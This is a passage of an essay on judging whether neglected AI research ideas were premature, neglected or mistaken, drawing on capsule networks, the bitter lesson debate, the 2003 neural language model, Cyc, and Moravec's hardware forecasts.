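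In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions of the capsule network design and found that many capsules received almost no corrections during training and stopped working. In one set of networks with 16 capsules per layer, an average of 5.9 were still active in the fourth layer. The connections between capsules also hardly changed from one picture to the next, so the networks were not identifying which parts belonged to which object. Faster chips would have produced the same problems sooner, but they might have let people try more repairs, so hardware may still have played some part.

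The hardware lottery is only partly a matter of luck. Saphra and colleagues point out that researchers can influence chip design and write algorithms for new hardware before it goes on sale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that a good match between algorithm and hardware speeds up progress by concentrating effort, but risks leaving too little for the alternatives. Its example is chips optimised for Transformers, which could hold back text diffusion, a method that generates a passage by gradually removing noise.

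### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a bolder conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that general methods that can use more and more computation end up far ahead, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. Doing so helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a method based on search or learning overtakes it. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those modelled on human understanding, and a similar shift happened in Go 20 years later. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with hand-entered knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

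A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning programs were full of human knowledge. The designers of convolutional networks, for example, built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He argued that a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's design and label its training data, so he thought the human effort had only shifted to these tasks.

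The theoretical version of this objection is that past examples alone never determine the answer to a new one, so every learning program needs some built-in preference among the patterns that fit, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains. But Sutton lists convolution among the few assumptions in modern vision networks, so the dispute is about how much to build in, and results since 2019 favour his position. Brooks also warned that rising costs and slowing progress in chips made the approach unsustainable, but companies then increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year.

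Another weakness of Sutton's rule as a guide to which ideas are premature is that it doesn't predict which general method will work best. In 2003, n-gram models and neural networks both learned from plain text and could use more computing power. Someone following the rule could have chosen either, and for the next several years n-grams would have been the better choice.

### Four questions

To judge a particular idea, one needs evidence about that idea, preferably evidence that people had or could have obtained at the time. Four questions cover most of it:

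1. Did a small version already beat its rivals?
2. Did its advantage grow with more data or computing power?
3. Could anyone at the time have paid for the next step?
4. What else did somebody have to invent first?

The second question matters because an idea that is behind may be catching up. Suppose, as Banko and Brill found for their task, that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in data. If a new method is g points behind but gains s points more than its rival per tenfold increase, it draws level when the data has grown by a factor of

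10^(g/s).

With g = 2 and s = 1, the new method needs 100 times as much data to catch up. If s is really 0.5, it needs 10,000 times as much, and if s is zero, it never catches up. A small error in measuring s therefore greatly changes the forecast.

An idea that was ahead or catching up was premature if it later worked, but at the time nobody had the resources to take the next step or the step required something not yet invented. It was neglected if somebody could have taken the next step with the resources and inventions that already existed. It was mistaken if it still failed after its supporters got what they had asked for.

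| Idea | Small version ahead | Advantage grew | Next step affordable | Missing inventions | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural language model, 2003 | Yes | Apparently not | For a large company | Cheaper training, better network designs | Mostly premature |
| Larger unlabelled corpora, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Neglected for a few years |
| Larger labelled corpora, 2001 | Yes | Probably | For a government or large company | A cheap way to organise labelling | Partly premature |
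| Cyc, 1984 | In one test | No | Yes | A program that could learn by reading | Mistaken as a plan |
| Automatic literature-based discovery, 1986 | Only by hand | Unknown | Yes | A good way to rank possible links | Still open in 2013 |

The 2003 results for the neural language model would have misled anyone who extrapolated from them. The model's advantage was 19% on 800,000 words and 7% on 14 million. With corpus size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those two points reaches zero at about 75 million words.

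A big company could have run a larger test. If the work had divided perfectly, 650 processors could have made five passes through a billion words in three months, and Google was using more than a thousand for translation by 2005. The result might have corrected the impression that the advantage was shrinking. But the test would not have produced a replacement for n-grams, because that also required later training methods and designs.

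**Larger corpora.** Banko and Brill's case for using more unlabelled text passes every test, and search companies acted on the same idea within a few years. For labelled text, they considered it clearly infeasible to spend $15 million on a billion grammatical tags. Cyc had cost $50 million by 2001, so sponsors were evidently willing to pay such sums for handmade knowledge, though for a different project. Labelling on that scale also required a way to hire and check thousands of people, which the builders of ImageNet later found in an online marketplace.

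Cyc is easier to check than most projects because Lenat, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, tied each of his main hypotheses to a threshold beyond which programs would behave in a qualitatively different way. Cyc reached its threshold of a million statements by 1995, but it did not then start gathering knowledge in bulk on its own.

Lenat wrote that year that his team had deliberately avoided "free-lunch tactics" such as language understanding and machine learning. But the next stage of his plan was a program that learned by reading, which needed both. The plan was therefore mistaken by his own standard, though its goal should be judged separately. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), who include the leader of the Watson project, write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the aim of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists in AI.

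A shortage of text was not the obstacle to automating Swanson's method of literature-based discovery, and more literature can even make the task harder. If the number of linking terms doubles and each term leads to twice as many subjects, a program has four times as many paths to rank. Recovering the known fish-oil link could not settle whether the automatic version was premature or mistaken. To settle that, somebody has to test a system's top suggestions when nobody knows the answers and count how many prove useful.

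### Hindsight and the ideas nobody remembers

People tend to remember an ignored idea only if it later succeeded, and a list of such ideas makes the critics who rejected them look like poor judges. Even the large citation study by Ke and colleagues has some of this survivorship bias, because it started with 35 million papers and left out the nearly 13 million that had never been cited.

*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) gives a rough base rate. A paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Suppose a test passed 90% of future sleeping beauties and 10% of other papers. Out of 1,000 ignored papers, it would pass about 100 failures and probably the one success, so a paper that passed would still have less than a 1% chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. The rate for serious research programmes is probably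 higher, since most papers were never meant to start one, but nobody has measured it.

Hindsight also distorts the answers to the four questions. A reader in 2026 can list what the neural language model lacked because the Transformer and its training methods are now in textbooks, but nobody could have written that list in 2003. One safeguard is to ask the same questions about an idea that seemed equally promising and then faded. In 2009, for example, deep belief networks seemed at least as promising as convolutional networks, but convolutional networks displaced them within a few years.

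### Moravec's threshold

Supporters of a failed idea can always say that it only needed more computing power. If it fails again on a machine 1,000 times faster, they can ask for a machine 1,000 times faster still. No experiment can refute them unless they say beforehand how much computing power they need and what result they expect.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did this. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue of the eye. He estimated that it detects a million edges and movements ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

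1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. From the number of connections between brain cells, he estimated that it would also take 100 terabytes of memory. He predicted that machines costing around $1,000 would have this much processing power and memory in the 2020s.

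The forecast for speed was good. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. It went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Its operations are less flexible than the general instructions in the forecast, but they are the kind that neural networks need.

Moravec's forecast for memory was much too optimistic. He specified 100 terabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes, less than a three-thousandth of that. At the August 2026 price of $12 per gigabyte, 100 terabytes of DRAM would cost $1.2 million. He had assumed that memory would keep pace with computing speed, as it had since the first electronic computers, but after 2010 the price of memory fell much more slowly.

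Moravec also underestimated how much computation training would need. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robot's own computer. At that speed, the 10^26 operations that a leading model of 2026 needs would take about 32 years. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he expected AI to arrive only once computers were cheap. Companies now spend over $100 million on a single training run, because millions of people can use copies of the result. Moravec had noticed that programs can be copied after training, but did not conclude that this would justify larger training budgets.

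Hans Moravec's threshold was uncertain. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of his forecasts, gives an early estimate of a trillion operations per second, a hundredth of his later figure. He had found that transistor prices fell a hundredfold per decade, so a hundredfold revision moves the forecast date by ten years.

Hardware is also only part of the forecast. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives the same figure of 100 trillion instructions per second but expects robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after the hardware becomes cheap. That date is still in the future, but he got part of the order right, since he expected machines to master chess and theorem proving before hand-eye coordination.

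### Ideas that fail today

A forecaster can use falling prices to estimate when a given amount of computation will become affordable, but not when somebody will invent a missing method. Even the estimate for computation depends on who gets the machines. By Moravec's account, computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because budgets had shrunk and more groups shared them. A forecast of AI progress based on the best computers of those years would have been decades too early.

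Most ideas that fail in 2026 will probably keep failing. The best reason to expect otherwise of an idea is that a small version beats well-tuned alternatives, by a margin that grows over several successive increases in size. Lack of money is a less plausible explanation for failure than it was in 2003, at least for methods that run well on standard chips. For a method that doesn't, researchers can compare results after the same number of operations instead of the same number of hours. Better hardware might rescue a method that wins this comparison, but is unlikely to be enough for one that loses, perhaps because of a fault like the one in capsule networks.

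Supporters who still believe an idea needs more computing power can name how much it needs and the score it should then reach on a specific test. If the idea gets that much computing power and misses the score, a forecaster should lower their estimate of its chances, even if its supporters have found a reason to ask for more.
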